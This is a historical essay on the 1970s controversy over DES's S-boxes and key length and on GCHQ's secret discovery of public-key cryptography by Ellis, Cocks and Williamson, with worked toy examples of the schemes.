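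Tuchman told the workshop that the trouble over the S-boxes started when IBM asked for approval to export the algorithm. IBM learned that it had "inadvertently utilized classified design principles", and the NSA asked it not to reveal them. If that is right, IBM had found the principles independently and the NSA recognised them. Coppersmith's account is consistent with this, as is Tuchman's later email, in which he credits IBM Research with finding the T attack (IBM's name for differential cryptanalysis). None of the witnesses says that the NSA taught IBM about the attack.

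The NSA may still have improved on what IBM had. The agency released two redacted versions of Johnson's page on DES, and the National Security Archive, a private research institute, obtained the less redacted one through a freedom-of-information request. That version includes a sentence that describes the NSA working closely with IBM to strengthen the cipher against everything except brute force, and to strengthen the S-boxes in particular. The sentence is the best evidence for the popular story, but it describes collaboration and does not mention the NSA substituting its own tables.

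The NSA's comments of June 1977, however, are weak evidence that IBM produced the final S-boxes. They respond to a study of DES by the Lexar Corporation, which wanted to use the cipher for large transfers of money. Lexar had found a lot of structure in the S-boxes, and the NSA wrote that some of it was "probably" due to the design criteria and that some might come from chip layout or from anomalies in a computer program. The NSA would not have needed to guess if it had made the tables itself, though it could have pretended to guess if it had something to hide.

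Konheim's remark could also be true without meaning what people usually take it to mean. According to the NSA's comments, the designers chose S-boxes at random and then tested them against the criteria. Adding a rule and repeating such a search would probably produce eight completely new tables. So if the NSA suggested one more criterion, or a stricter version of an existing one, all the boxes could have changed. This is only a conjecture, but it would make Konheim's memory compatible with Tuchman's statement that IBM picked the final boxes from a large set of good ones because those boxes needed the smallest circuits.

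The accounts agree that IBM created the cipher, that the NSA examined it and gave advice before NBS adopted it, and that the NSA asked for the design criteria to be kept secret. They do not settle whether any particular criterion or table came from the NSA. Even Coppersmith is vague about who decided not to publish the criteria, writing that "it was decided" after discussions with the NSA.

Who produced the final S-boxes matters less to the security of DES than it seems to, because the tables satisfy the criteria that Coppersmith published. If the NSA hid a weakness in them, differential cryptanalysis does not find it, and nobody has made it public in the half-century since NBS published the tables. The best published shortcut, Matsui's, needs trillions of known messages encrypted under one key, which would make it a poor backdoor. Failed searches cannot prove that there is no backdoor, but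 nobody has confirmed the critics' suspicion of the S-boxes despite ample opportunity.

### What outsiders could see

The critics were few and had very little information to work with. In its briefing for the workshop, NBS estimated that fewer than 50 people outside the NSA were doing research in cryptography, about 35 of them at universities. It had found only elementary textbooks, four or five colleges that taught the subject, and no professional society it could ask for an opinion. NBS gave this as its reason for asking the NSA to help judge the candidates. The critics distrusted the NSA, which was the only body able to assess DES thoroughly.

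Two outside groups had analyzed the published S-box tables by September 1976. At Stanford, Hellman, Diffie and their colleagues had found regularities that chance would not produce, and had worked out some of the design rules from them. Lexar had looked for relations between input and output that held more often than they should, compared the rows of each table with one another, and checked for boxes that were linear or nearly so. Its paper reported no such boxes, but it did report that the fourth S-box was 75% redundant, meaning that a quarter of its information was enough to reconstruct the rest. In the same box, the rearrangement that turns the first row into the second also turns the third into the fourth.

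To an outsider, such patterns could be side effects of rules that made the cipher stronger, or traces of a trapdoor. Branstad and colleagues report that one participant who had analysed the structure found no weakness in it, but thought it might resemble structure that could hide one. John Scantlin of Lexar said that he understood how the algorithm worked but not why, and that his company grew more uneasy the further it took its analysis.

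NBS received the NSA's reply to Lexar five months after issuing the standard. The reply was more informative than the agency's reputation would suggest. The NSA went through Lexar's paper page by page and confirmed that some of the patterns were design criteria. One criterion was that changing one input bit must change at least two output bits, and another was that changing the two middle input bits must also change at least two. Coppersmith listed these in 1994 as S-4 and S-5. On most of the other patterns, including the odd fourth box, the NSA answered that the structure was interesting but that nobody had discovered a weakness in it.

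A government report published some of the "secret" criteria in September 1977. The NSA could confirm these rules with little risk of revealing differential cryptanalysis, because a reader could take them for ordinary good mixing. Its comments omit S-7 and S-8, which limit how often an output difference may recur and would have pointed to the attack. This selection supports Coppersmith's explanation that the silence was meant to protect the attack, but nobody could have recognised this purpose in 1977 without already knowing about the attack.

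At the workshop, 42 people from government, industry and universities argued over whether the secrecy mattered. Julian Bigelow of the Institute for Advanced Study, who was chairing, said the design principles were not relevant because the algorithm was fully specified. A full specification is enough for someone building a DES chip, but not for someone deciding whether to trust one. Even according to the workshop's own summary, publishing the criteria would have made independent verification easier. Hellman asked whether all of IBM's attempted attacks were classified too. Tuchman said they were, and that the NSA had asked IBM not to release the details of any attack it had tried.

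IBM therefore asked the workshop participants to trust its analysis without seeing it. Tuchman told them that IBM had spent 17 man-years on the analysis, had hired outside consultants, and had found no shortcut for breaking the cipher. Konheim names two consultants, Edward Glaser and James Simons. Glaser, a computer-security researcher, claimed that he could break Lucifer with 20 pairs of plaintext and ciphertext, but failed. Simons, a mathematician who had worked for an NSA contractor, reported finding no attack much better than trial and error. Konheim adds that neither man found evidence for the rumour that the NSA had suggested a backdoor. The two men were not equally independent of the NSA, and the workshop participants did not have their reports.

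The defenders' best argument was that nobody had found anything wrong. "If there is something wrong with the S-boxes, please tell us so", said S. Jeffery of NBS, who thought it improper to assume misconduct without evidence. Bigelow called the idea of a trapdoor foolish. They turned out to be right, but the failure to find a flaw was weak evidence that none existed. Fewer than 50 people had been able to look, most of them for little more than a year, and only IBM's own staff among them knew of the attack that mattered most.

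Some of the critics' proposals would have seriously weakened DES. Neil Sloane, a mathematician at Bell Labs, wanted NBS to replace the S-boxes with random ones. David Kahn asked why the designers had not picked them at random. Others suggested XORing together three sets of S-boxes, one each from IBM, NBS and the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, presumably so that no single party could plant a weakness. The combination would have been close to random. Random S-boxes give little protection against differential cryptanalysis, so these changes, meant to prevent a backdoor that probably did not exist, would have left DES vulnerable to anyone who discovered that attack.

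Robert Morris, also of Bell Labs, came closest to the truth with the information available to him. He disagreed sharply with Sloane and said that well-designed S-boxes must be significantly better than random ones. He thought the algorithm was probably the best that anyone could devise under the circumstances. He was also shocked that IBM would not discuss the design, and he wanted the information released. Most participants accepted IBM's explanation that it had chosen the S-box entries to strengthen the cipher, and the workshop recommended that NBS adopt DES while work on testing it continued.

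Hellman was more moderate than the paranoid academics described in later accounts. He said that the NSA clearly had a vested interest in a weak algorithm, but also that DES was probably the best standard the government could issue at that point. His objection, he said, was to the classified material behind it. Most of the critics complained that they could not rule out a trapdoor, and they were right about that.

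### The Senate's inquiry

The controversy reached Congress in late 1977. Staff of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence interviewed scientists and engineers from the NSA, NBS, IBM and several other organizations, reviewed more than 200 pages of documents, and wrote a classified study. The public got a four-page summary in April 1978, which rejected the charge that the NSA had tampered with DES to create a trapdoor. Johnson describes the result as a "clean bill of health" that did little to quiet the academics.

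The critics had good reasons to stay unsatisfied. The summary does not describe any test of the S-boxes. A footnote wrongly describes the S-box structure as the part of the algorithm that "governs the iterative process"; the S-boxes are lookup tables and do not control the rounds. The summary also dates the second workshop a year too late. These errors suggest that the staff could not check the mathematics and were reporting what people had told them, though they don't show that the main finding was wrong. The staff also said they could not settle the scientific dispute over how long a search of the keys would take.

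Another finding in the Senate summary was accurate but left out a good deal. In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the IEEE to warn that publishing papers on cryptography might break export regulations. The Senate staff concluded that he had acted on his own. Johnson agrees, but he adds that the NSA was then hunting "diligently" for a way to stop cryptography from going public, and that people inside the agency were discussing the export rules as one way to do it.

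On the other hand, the summary disclosed that the NSA had helped with the S-boxes and had persuaded IBM to use a shorter key, neither of which IBM or the NSA had volunteered at the workshop. Officials trying to end the controversy had no reason to invent either. Hellman had said at the workshop that he had information that IBM designed the algorithm but the NSA set the key size. Eighteen months later, a Senate committee largely confirmed this.

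### The length of the key

According to the fuller copy of Johnson's history, the NSA tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Tuchman's email instead says that the limits of the chip decided the key length. Both may have played a part. Jeffery told the workshop that, according to Motorola, a 10% increase in the complexity of its chip would delay production by about two years, and that Collins Radio could not make its high-speed chip with a longer key. But Howard Campaigne, who led the workshop's mathematics group, saw no real limit on the size of the key. The DES chip already takes in 64 bits of key and uses eight of them only to check for errors, and chip design does not explain why the NSA wanted 48.

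Removing eight bits from a key makes the search $2^8 = 256$ times shorter. The table applies that factor to three machines. The 56-bit figures come from the historical record, and the other two columns are calculated from them.

| Machine | 48-bit key | 56-bit key | 64-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government's existing computers in 1976 | 66 years | 17,000 years | 4.4 million years |
| The special-purpose machine that the workshops debated | 5 minutes | 20 hours | 7 months |
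| The machine that broke DES in 1998 | 13 minutes | 56 hours | 20 months |

Hellman told the workshop that the cost of computing was falling by a factor of ten every five years. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 256 in about twelve years. Shortening the key from 64 bits to 56 cut the number of possible keys by the same factor, so an attacker with a given budget could search them all about twelve years sooner. A 48-bit key would have brought that date forward by another twelve years.

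The workshop was broadly friendly to DES and recommended its adoption, but its participants rejected the 48-bit key length that the NSA had argued for in private. They agreed that 48 bits was too short for most applications and would have been unacceptable as the basis of a standard. They judged 56 bits adequate for business at the time and thought 64 would have been better.

People disagreed about when searching every possible 56-bit key would become practical, because the answer depended on the price of a machine that did not yet exist.

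| Source | Cost | Date | Time for a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBS officials | Existing computers | 1976 | 17,000 years |
| Majority at the first workshop | $10 to $12 million | After 2 to 10 years of building | 6 months to 10 years |
| Most pessimistic estimate at the first workshop | $72 million | 1990 | About 20 hours |
| Tuchman | About $200 million | 1981 at the earliest | A day per key |
| Diffie and Hellman | $20 million | 1977 | About 12 hours per key |
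| What happened | About $250,000 | 1998 | 56 hours |

The 17,000-year figure was honest, but it did not address the attack the critics had in mind, which used a machine built from about a million identical chips that did nothing except try DES keys. If each chip tried a million keys a second, the machine would try a trillion a second and get through all $7.2 \times 10^{16}$ keys in 20 hours. Tuchman did not dispute that such a machine could work, but he put its price at ten times Hellman's figure once IBM had paid for development. He also thought that it would have a low probability of success and that no one would ever build one.

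In June 1997 the DESCHALL project, a group of volunteers who pooled their computers, became the first to break a DES message publicly. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a private civil-liberties charity, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine it had built for the purpose. Six months later the same machine and a network of volunteers together found one in 22 hours and 15 minutes. The machine cost about an eightieth of what Diffie and Hellman had estimated and about an eight-hundredth of what Tuchman, who thought nobody would build one, had estimated.

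The critics' timing was wrong, however. Diffie and Hellman expected the price of their machine to fall from $20 million to $200,000 in ten years, which would have put DES within reach of a small company by 1987. The Foundation's machine cost about $200,000 in 1998, and it was slower than the one they had described. The workshop report records the critics' fear that 56 bits would not hold up for the next 10 to 20 years. The first public break came just after that period ended, counting from 1976. A government may have broken DES earlier in secret. A search machine would have been an obvious project for an intelligence agency, but the public record does not show that any agency built one.

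Defenders of DES can point out that nobody had promised more. The Senate staff reported that the overwhelming majority of the scientists they consulted thought DES more than adequate for unclassified data for at least five to ten years. That period ended between 1983 and 1988 with no public break in sight, so the official position was accurate if judged only as a forecast. Ruth Davis, who ran NBS's computing institute, also told the workshop that NBS would review the standard every five years, and Herbert Bright, a software consultant, reminded the critics that a standard can always be changed.

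But the government reaffirmed DES in 1983, in 1988 and again at the end of 1993, well past the period for which the scientists had vouched. Banks had bought equipment that used it, and replacing a standard is slow and expensive once an industry depends on it. An eavesdropper could also have recorded messages in the 1980s and waited for the price of a key search to fall. The people who chose the key length in the 1970s were in effect choosing it for the 1990s, and an extra eight bits would have cost far less at the start than after the equipment was in use.

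The workshop suggested that anyone who needed more security encrypt twice, with two chips and two keys. Morris and others said that this doubled the effective length of the key, which is true against a simple search, since there are $2^{112}$ pairs of keys. But an attacker who has one message and its ciphertext can encrypt the message under every possible first key, store the results, then decrypt the ciphertext under every possible second key and look for a match. That takes about $2^{57}$ operations instead of $2^{112}$. No one in 1976 had nearly enough storage for this attack, so double encryption would have helped in practice, but much less than its advocates thought. Encrypting three times works better, and it kept DES in use after 1998.

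Morris acknowledged that, with its short key, DES applied once was secure against people and organisations with purely economic motives, but not against those with political or military aims. Hellman had pointed out that the important communications link between New York and Washington would use a special NSA algorithm instead of DES.

The NSA's internal history would also lead us to expect this. Johnson confirms that the agency was divided over whether to help NBS, much as Kahn had guessed in 1979. He writes that after those who wanted to help won, the debate turned to "minimizing the damage". A single standard might drive other ciphers off the market and leave the NSA with fewer to worry about. If brute force were the only attack that worked on that standard, and the key were short enough to make brute force expensive but possible, the attackers with the largest budgets would have the best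 chance of reading messages encrypted with it.

The critics were right that the NSA had an interest in a cipher with limited strength and had acted on that interest. They were wrong to suspect the S-boxes, which the NSA seems to have helped strengthen. The weakness was the key length, which was stated in the published standard. It was not a backdoor, because it gave the NSA no private way in, and any other government that could afford a key-search machine could have exploited it too.

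## What did GCHQ discover about public-key cryptography, and what came of it?

A longer key would have made DES harder to break, but the sender and receiver would still have needed a safe way to share it. By the end of 1974, three people at GCHQ had worked out how to communicate secretly without first sharing a secret key. James Ellis argued in 1970 that this was possible, Clifford Cocks found a method in 1973 that is essentially RSA, and Malcolm Williamson then found the key exchange now named after Diffie and Hellman. There is good evidence that they made these discoveries first. But GCHQ did not use the work at the time, and its staff apparently missed digital signatures, now one of the main uses of public-key cryptography.

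### Ellis's argument

In *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography*, an extract from his history of codes, Singh (1999) reports that the British military expected small, cheap radios to keep every soldier in constant contact with his officer. Encrypting these messages would have required more keys than anyone could deliver. At the start of 1969 the military asked Ellis to look for ways to cope with this problem, and even a 10% saving would have made a real difference to its security budget. Ellis questioned whether the sender and receiver needed to share a secret at all.

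In a Bell Telephone Laboratories report of October 1944, Ellis found a counterexample to the seemingly obvious rule that a sender and receiver must share a secret. The receiver must know something that an interceptor doesn't, and it had seemed that the sender must know it too, or it could have no effect on the message. The report, whose author is unnamed, proposed protecting a telephone line by having the receiver add noise to it. The noise drowns out the caller's voice for anyone tapping the line, but the receiver knows what noise he added and can subtract it. The caller needs no key and never learns what the noise was.

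Ellis pointed out that an interceptor could connect an identical receiver at the same point on the line and still hear nothing useful. If the interceptor added noise, he would only spoil the call for the intended recipient and reveal his presence. The recipient has the advantage because he takes part in the encryption, whereas in every earlier system he only waited for the ciphertext.

The telephone scheme was impractical and worked on continuous signals, so Ellis still had to show that something similar was possible with digits. He recalled in his 1987 memoir that the question came to him in bed one night and the proof took a few minutes. A cipher machine with no random element always gives the same output for the same input, so a large enough table of inputs and outputs describes it completely. Ellis could therefore reason about tables without designing a machine.

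He used three tables, M1, M2 and M3, and assumed that the interceptor had copies of them all. The receiver picks a secret random number $k$, looks it up in M1 and sends the result, $x$, to the sender. The sender uses $x$ to choose a column of M2, looks up his message $p$ in that column and sends back the entry, $z$. The receiver then looks up $k$ and $z$ in M3 and finds $p$. Here is a toy M2 for three possible messages:

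| Message $p$ | Column $x=1$ | Column $x=2$ | Column $x=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose M1 turns $k=2$ into $x=1$. To send the message 3, the sender looks it up in column 1 of M2, finds 1, and sends that. The column for $k=2$ in M3 reverses column 1 of M2, so the receiver looks up 1 there and reads off 3.

The interceptor knows $x$ and $z$ and could find the message by searching column 1 for the entry 1. This is easy with three entries, but with messages of 100 bits, or about 20 letters, the column has $2^{100}$ entries in random order, and searching it would take far too long. He could instead search M1 for the $k$ that produced $x$, but the receiver can make that table just as large.

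So the interceptor always has enough information to find the message, and only the amount of work stops him. Ellis said this himself. He also advised padding stereotyped messages with random material, because anyone who can guess the whole message can encrypt the guess and see whether it matches the intercepted text, which is still a concern today.

Ellis did not intend anyone to build the tables. M2 would need $2^{200}$ entries, making it even less feasible than the interceptor's search, and he admitted that his argument might look specious for this reason. He used the tables to show that the requirements did not contradict each other, so no theorem could rule out a system of this kind on principle, and someone might find a compact formula that behaved like the tables. He called this an existence theorem and added that a practical system might still be impossible.

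Ellis had already looked for a formula, and some attempts had "seemed tantalisingly near to success". He suggested looking for a process that could be reversed only by someone who knew the inverse of another function used in it, and the solution turned out to be of this kind. Richard Walton, a colleague, later paraphrased GCHQ management's still-classified reactions for Singh. The experts agreed that Ellis was right, but they could not think of a way to do it, and for three years nobody at GCHQ could.

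### Cocks's scheme

Cocks joined GCHQ in September 1973 after abandoning a doctorate in number theory. About six weeks later his mentor, Nick Patterson, told him about Ellis's problem. Cocks told Singh that he solved it in half an hour. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, he attributes this partly to not realising how many people had already failed and partly to Patterson's mathematical description of the problem. He needed an operation that was easy to do and hard to undo, and multiplying two large primes was a natural candidate for a number theorist.

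Cocks (1973) set out the whole scheme in a few paragraphs in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*. Below, "mod $N$" means that only the remainder after division by $N$ counts, and $\equiv$ means that two numbers leave the same remainder.

1. The receiver picks two primes, $P$ and $Q$, such that $P$ does not divide $Q-1$ and $Q$ does not divide $P-1$. He sends out $N = PQ$ and keeps $P$ and $Q$ to himself.
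2. The sender writes the message as a number $M$ between 0 and $N$ and sends $C = M^N \bmod N$.
3. The receiver finds $P'$ and $Q'$ such that $PP' \equiv 1 \pmod{Q-1}$ and $QQ' \equiv 1 \pmod{P-1}$.
4. He computes $C^{P'} \bmod Q$, which is the remainder of $M$ on division by $Q$, and $C^{Q'} \bmod P$, which is its remainder on division by $P$. Only one number from 0 to $N-1$ has both remainders, and that number is $M$.

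If $P = 5$ and $Q = 7$, then $N = 35$. To encrypt the message 3, the sender raises 3 to the 35th power and divides by 35, which leaves the remainder $C = 12$.

The receiver needs $5P' \equiv 1 \pmod 6$, which gives $P' = 5$ because 25 is one more than a multiple of 6. He also needs $7Q' \equiv 1 \pmod 4$, which gives $Q' = 3$ because 21 is one more than a multiple of 4. Then

$$12^5 \equiv 3 \pmod 7 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 12^3 \equiv 3 \pmod 5$$

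The only number below 35 that leaves a remainder of 3 both times is 3 itself, so he has the message.

The method works because of a theorem that Fermat stated in the seventeenth century. If $Q$ is prime, then $M^Q \equiv M \pmod Q$, and if $Q$ does not divide $M$, then $M^{Q-1} \equiv 1 \pmod Q$. So

$$C^{P'} \equiv M^{PQP'} = (M^Q)^{PP'} \equiv M^{PP'} \equiv M \pmod Q$$

The last step holds because $PP'$ is one more than a multiple of $Q-1$. The same reasoning with $P$ and $Q$ exchanged gives the other remainder. An interceptor who knows only $N$ can't find $P'$ or $Q'$ without factorising $N$.

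The number 35 is easy to factorise, but Cocks estimated that for a large $N$ the interceptor's work would grow roughly as $N^{1/4}$, or about $10^{25}$ steps for a number of 100 digits. The work for the sender and receiver would grow only as the square or cube of the number of digits. Mathematicians have since found much faster ways to factorise, so the scheme needs longer numbers than this estimate suggests, but the interceptor still has far more work to do than the sender and receiver.

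Cocks also noticed that the interceptor can produce as many pairs of messages and ciphertexts as he likes, since he knows how to encrypt. A public-key scheme must therefore be designed to resist chosen-plaintext attacks. Differential cryptanalysis of DES is such an attack, but it is hard to carry out because the attacker can't easily obtain the ciphertexts for the plaintexts he chooses.

In RSA, the receiver picks two numbers $e$ and $d$ with $ed \equiv 1 \pmod{(P-1)(Q-1)}$ and publishes $e$ along with $N$. The sender computes $C = M^e \bmod N$, and the receiver computes $M = C^d \bmod N$. Cocks's encryption is the case where $e = N$. In the example, $(P-1)(Q-1)$ is 24 and $N$ is 35, so $d = 11$, and $12^{11}$ leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 35.

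Ellis called the differences superficial, which seems fair for the mathematics, but they affect speed. Cocks's decryption is faster than the original RSA procedure because it works with the two smaller primes separately, a shortcut that RSA users later adopted. RSA encryption can be much faster than Cocks's because $e$ can be small. With $e = 3$ the sender needs two multiplications, whereas raising a number to the power of a 1,000-bit $N$, as Cocks's method requires, takes around 1,500.

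### Williamson's key exchange

Williamson and Cocks had been friends since school and competed together in the Mathematical Olympiad. When Cocks explained his scheme, Williamson didn't believe it. According to Singh, he took the problem home, against the rules, and spent five hours looking for a mistake, but found another solution instead.

Williamson (1974) describes a version in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* that works like a box with two padlocks. The sender locks the box and posts it, and the receiver adds his own padlock and posts it back. The sender then removes the first padlock and returns the box to the receiver, who removes the second. Nobody sends a key, and the box is always locked in the post. In Williamson's scheme, exponents serve as the padlocks. The sender turns the message $A$ into $A^k$, the receiver turns this into $A^{kl}$, the sender undoes $k$ to leave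 $A^l$, and the receiver undoes $l$ to recover $A$. This works because the order of the exponents makes no difference. The drawback is that each message takes three transmissions.

His later scheme is simpler and doesn't carry a message at all. Both sides, and the interceptor, know a base $x$ and a modulus $q$. One side picks a secret number $a$ and sends $x^a$, and the other picks a secret $b$ and sends $x^b$. Each raises what it receives to the power of its own secret, so both end up with $x^{ab}$ and can use it as a key for an ordinary cipher. With $x = 2$, $q = 11$, $a = 4$ and $b = 7$, for example, they send each other 5 and 7, and

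$$7^4 \equiv 5^7 \equiv 3 \pmod{11}$$

An interceptor who could work out $a$ from $x^a$ would have the key, but nobody has published a fast general method of doing this with large numbers on an ordinary computer. Diffie and Hellman's scheme of November 1976 is the same, except that it requires $q$ to be prime. Ellis described the method at internal talks so often that colleagues credited him with it, but in his memoir he insisted that the credit was Williamson's.

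Williamson thought of this scheme in autumn 1974 but did not write it up until August 1976, partly because he had lost confidence. In *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (Williamson, 1976), he says he is in "an embarrassing position" because he has come to doubt the whole theory, as he cannot prove that his method is secure. He also describes a trick for getting many keys out of a few transmissions, but feels that it ought to have a flaw and asks if anyone can find one. He regrets lacking the background to follow a recent paper on computational complexity in the open literature.

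The journalist Duncan Campbell, writing in Times Higher Education in 1999, saw this as a sign of what is wrong with small closed communities. An academic in Williamson's position could have asked anyone in the world. The criticism is reasonable, but asking would not have produced the proof, because nobody has yet proved that RSA or the Diffie–Hellman exchange is secure. The Americans published without one and let other people attack their schemes. Years of failed attacks gave users a kind of confidence that Williamson could not get.

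### How long outsiders took

| Idea | Written up at GCHQ | Published by outsiders | Rediscovery lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| Cocks's scheme, later RSA | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| Williamson's simpler key exchange | August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months |

GCHQ was about two years ahead on the last discovery, if we count from the autumn when Williamson had the idea. Its lead was therefore longest for the general concept and shrank as the work became more concrete.

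People at GCHQ did not see how fast outside researchers were catching up. Bomgardner describes a classified paper of July 1976 in which Ellis responded to Diffie and Hellman's first public presentation. Ellis confirmed that what they wanted was possible but thought they had little idea how to achieve it, though they had a method about a month later.

A secret organisation can evidently be years ahead of everyone else. But GCHQ gave the public no advice based on this work, so its lead is not evidence that the unexplained advice of such organisations is sound.

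GCHQ's lead did not cover the whole subject either. Ralph Merkle and Hellman published a quite different kind of public-key scheme, the knapsack, and Ellis's memoir concedes that nobody in the closed community had anticipated it. The scheme relies on the difficulty of telling which numbers in a long list add up to a given total. The problem is easy if each number is larger than the sum of those before it, as in 2, 3, 7, because one can work down from the largest. The receiver disguises an easy list and publishes the result. Multiplying each number by 5 and keeping remainders mod 13 turns 2, 3, 7 into 10, 2, 9. To send the bits 101, the sender adds the first and last public numbers and gets 19. The receiver multiplies this by 8 to undo the disguise, gets 9 mod 13, and sees that it must be $2 + 7$.

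The knapsack turned out to be weak. Its disguise leaves traces, and at a 1982 conference Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, showed how to find a multiplier that removes it. Cocks used the knapsack in his 2008 slides to show that a hard mathematical problem does not guarantee a secure cipher. GCHQ hadn't missed a good cipher, but the public had learned from the knapsack's failure within about five years, and anyone designing the next scheme could read why it had failed.

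### Why GCHQ did not use it

Ellis's memoir is little help here because he says at the outset that he will not discuss applications or attempt an evaluation. The other evidence points to cost, doubts about security and a limited idea of who might want public-key cryptography.

Cocks gives cost as the main reason GCHQ did not adopt the scheme. He told Chalkdust that GCHQ thought very seriously about implementing it and decided, correctly in his view, that it was too expensive. It would have needed special-purpose hardware and still have been very slow. Since the aim was to save money on distributing keys, there was no point in a replacement that cost more.

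Williamson was more hopeful about the hardware than about the theory. In 1976 he estimated that two minicomputers could agree on 1,600 bits of key in about five minutes, and concluded that existing technology could do the job. Five minutes is too slow for encrypting individual messages but not obviously too slow for delivering keys, since 1,600 bits would make 28 DES keys. Management could still have been right about the price, because Williamson did not estimate what the machines would cost, and the military wanted keys for very large numbers of radios.

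GCHQ had not dropped the idea, however. In *The Authentication Problem*, a paper of December 1977, Ellis wrote that non-secret encryption was being considered for possible applications, and that many people feared spoofing would make it untenable. In spoofing, an enemy sends out his own public key under someone else's name and reads whatever comes back. Ellis had touched on this danger in 1970, noting that an interceptor could take part only by posing as the receiver and keeping the real one out. An impostor merely spoils the call on the noisy telephone line, but he gets the message under Cocks's scheme. Campbell's conclusion that GCHQ had apparently lost the idea until outsiders published it seems too strong.

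Ellis opened his 1970 report on non-secret encryption with the burden of sending secret keys, and further on he named remote key setting as "one very profitable use". Schneier was therefore wrong to argue in 1998 that the British never saw non-secret encryption as a solution to key management. He reasoned that armies distribute keys down the chain of command and that soldiers have no need to write to strangers. Konheim is also wrong to doubt, in his textbook *Computer Security and Cryptography*, that key distribution would have been a natural problem for GCHQ's cryptographers.

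Their point about strangers is better. GCHQ was trying to make an existing system of known users, such as brigade headquarters, cheaper to run. Internet shops have a different problem, because they need to take card numbers from customers they have never dealt with. Cocks recalls that hardly anyone outside governments had a professional interest in cryptography then, and he says he did not foresee where the technology would go.

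### Digital signatures

A digital signature lets anyone check who wrote a message and that nobody has altered it. RSA can produce one by running its steps in the opposite order. The author applies his private exponent $d$ to the message to make the signature, and anyone can apply the public exponent $e$ to the signature to check that this recovers the message. Only the holder of $d$ could have made the signature. The title of Rivest, Shamir and Adleman's 1977 paper lists digital signatures before public-key cryptosystems. Diffie and Hellman had introduced the idea of digital signatures the year before.

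The same trick works with Cocks's scheme, where the public exponent is $N$, but none of the released GCHQ papers from 1970 to 1976 mentions it. Even in 1987, when signatures had been public for a decade, Ellis praised RSA for using the same process in both directions, which is the property that makes signatures possible, but his reason was that it "simplifies the equipment needed". Schneier thinks that signatures never occurred to the British. That fits the released papers, although GCHQ has not released everything it wrote on the subject.

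The omission mattered to GCHQ because signatures help against spoofing. If both sides already have the public key of an authority they trust, that authority can sign a statement that a given key belongs to a given person, and an impostor can't forge it. A paper that MIT circulated in April 1977 therefore already contained the beginnings of an answer to the worry that Ellis reported that December.

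Outsiders also found uses that a communications agency had not been looking for. Campbell interviewed an American designer of systems for verifying arms-control treaties, who first learned of public-key methods from *Scientific American*. The designer started work at once, because a signature can prove that a sensor's readings are genuine. By 1986 RSA was running in American monitoring equipment around the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. Schneier wondered to Campbell whether British secrecy had delayed the end of the Cold War. A lag of three years is weak grounds for so large a suggestion, but the designer, who worked for Britain's closest ally, did lose that time.

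### The long silence

GCHQ shared Cocks's idea only with allied agencies. According to Singh, its managers initially rejected a patent because an application would have revealed the details, and because it was unclear in the early 1970s whether anyone could patent an algorithm. When Diffie and Hellman applied for their own patent, Williamson wanted GCHQ to go public and block it, but his superiors overruled him. By the early 1980s, some of them regretted it. RSA Data Security, the company that sold RSA products, was bought for $200 million in 1996.

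Diffie heard a rumour about the British work and went to Cheltenham in September 1982 to ask Ellis about it. In a classified memorandum that Bomgardner quotes, Ellis reported that he had even denied being a cryptographer. When Diffie suddenly asked how he had come to invent non-secret encryption, Ellis answered, "that is what you did. Who said I did?" In Singh's warmer version, Ellis hesitates and then tells Diffie that "you people did much more with it than we did". It is hard to choose between the two accounts, because Ellis was writing for employers who would not have liked an admission, and Diffie was remembering an evening when, by Ellis's account, three pints of strong cider had left him befuddled.

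By the mid-1980s GCHQ saw advantages in telling the story. Walton says it wanted to win the confidence of potential customers outside the military and diplomatic service. Then the retired intelligence officer Peter Wright published his memoirs, *Spycatcher*, which embarrassed the government so badly that GCHQ dropped the plan. In *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, Singh dates this to 1987, the year Ellis wrote his memoir and CESG decided to keep it internal. If Walton is right, the last ten years of secrecy had nothing to do with protecting a technique. LinuxSecurity, summarising an interview with Cocks and GCHQ's former chief scientist Ralph Benjamin, gives another motive, that publication would have shown how closely GCHQ worked with the NSA. This could explain why GCHQ hid the papers it had shared, but it is a poor reason for hiding the mathematics.

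A conference finally changed GCHQ's mind. Cocks was due to present some unclassified work on RSA in Cirencester on 18 December 1997, and someone in the audience might have asked whether he had invented it. Under the existing policy he would have had to lie, so GCHQ let him begin with a short history instead. Ellis had died on 25 November, a few weeks before the talk.

Cocks and Williamson both told Singh that they had accepted the lack of recognition as part of the job. But Cocks had found out about RSA from *Scientific American* over lunch, and the episode taught him about GCHQ's isolation. When he later became its chief mathematician, he pushed for closer links with universities and set up an institute in Bristol where academics spend half their time on GCHQ's problems and half on their own research.

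### Evidence for the British claim

In December 1997 the evidence for all of this was documents that GCHQ had chosen to release and had retyped. According to an undated post on a cryptography mailing list, *Pre-cursor to Non-Secret Encryption*, the retyping added errors and turned "X to the power N" into "X N", in a paper whose main idea is to raise a number to the power $N$. In the retyped version of Williamson's 1976 note, a basic step takes 25 milliseconds. At that speed his five-minute calculation would take nearly four days, so the retyping probably lost the Greek letter μ, which stands for "micro".

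Mistakes like these do not suggest a careful forgery, but they left room for doubt, and CESG would not provide the originals. Judith Field, who chaired the British Society for the History of Mathematics, told Campbell that this was "thoroughly unsatisfactory" and that historians needed authentic documents to be sure nobody had improved the wording or the dates. She was right to ask for them, because CESG was claiming after twenty years to have been first and was supporting the claim with text it had typed itself. It could easily have avoided the need for trust by releasing the originals.

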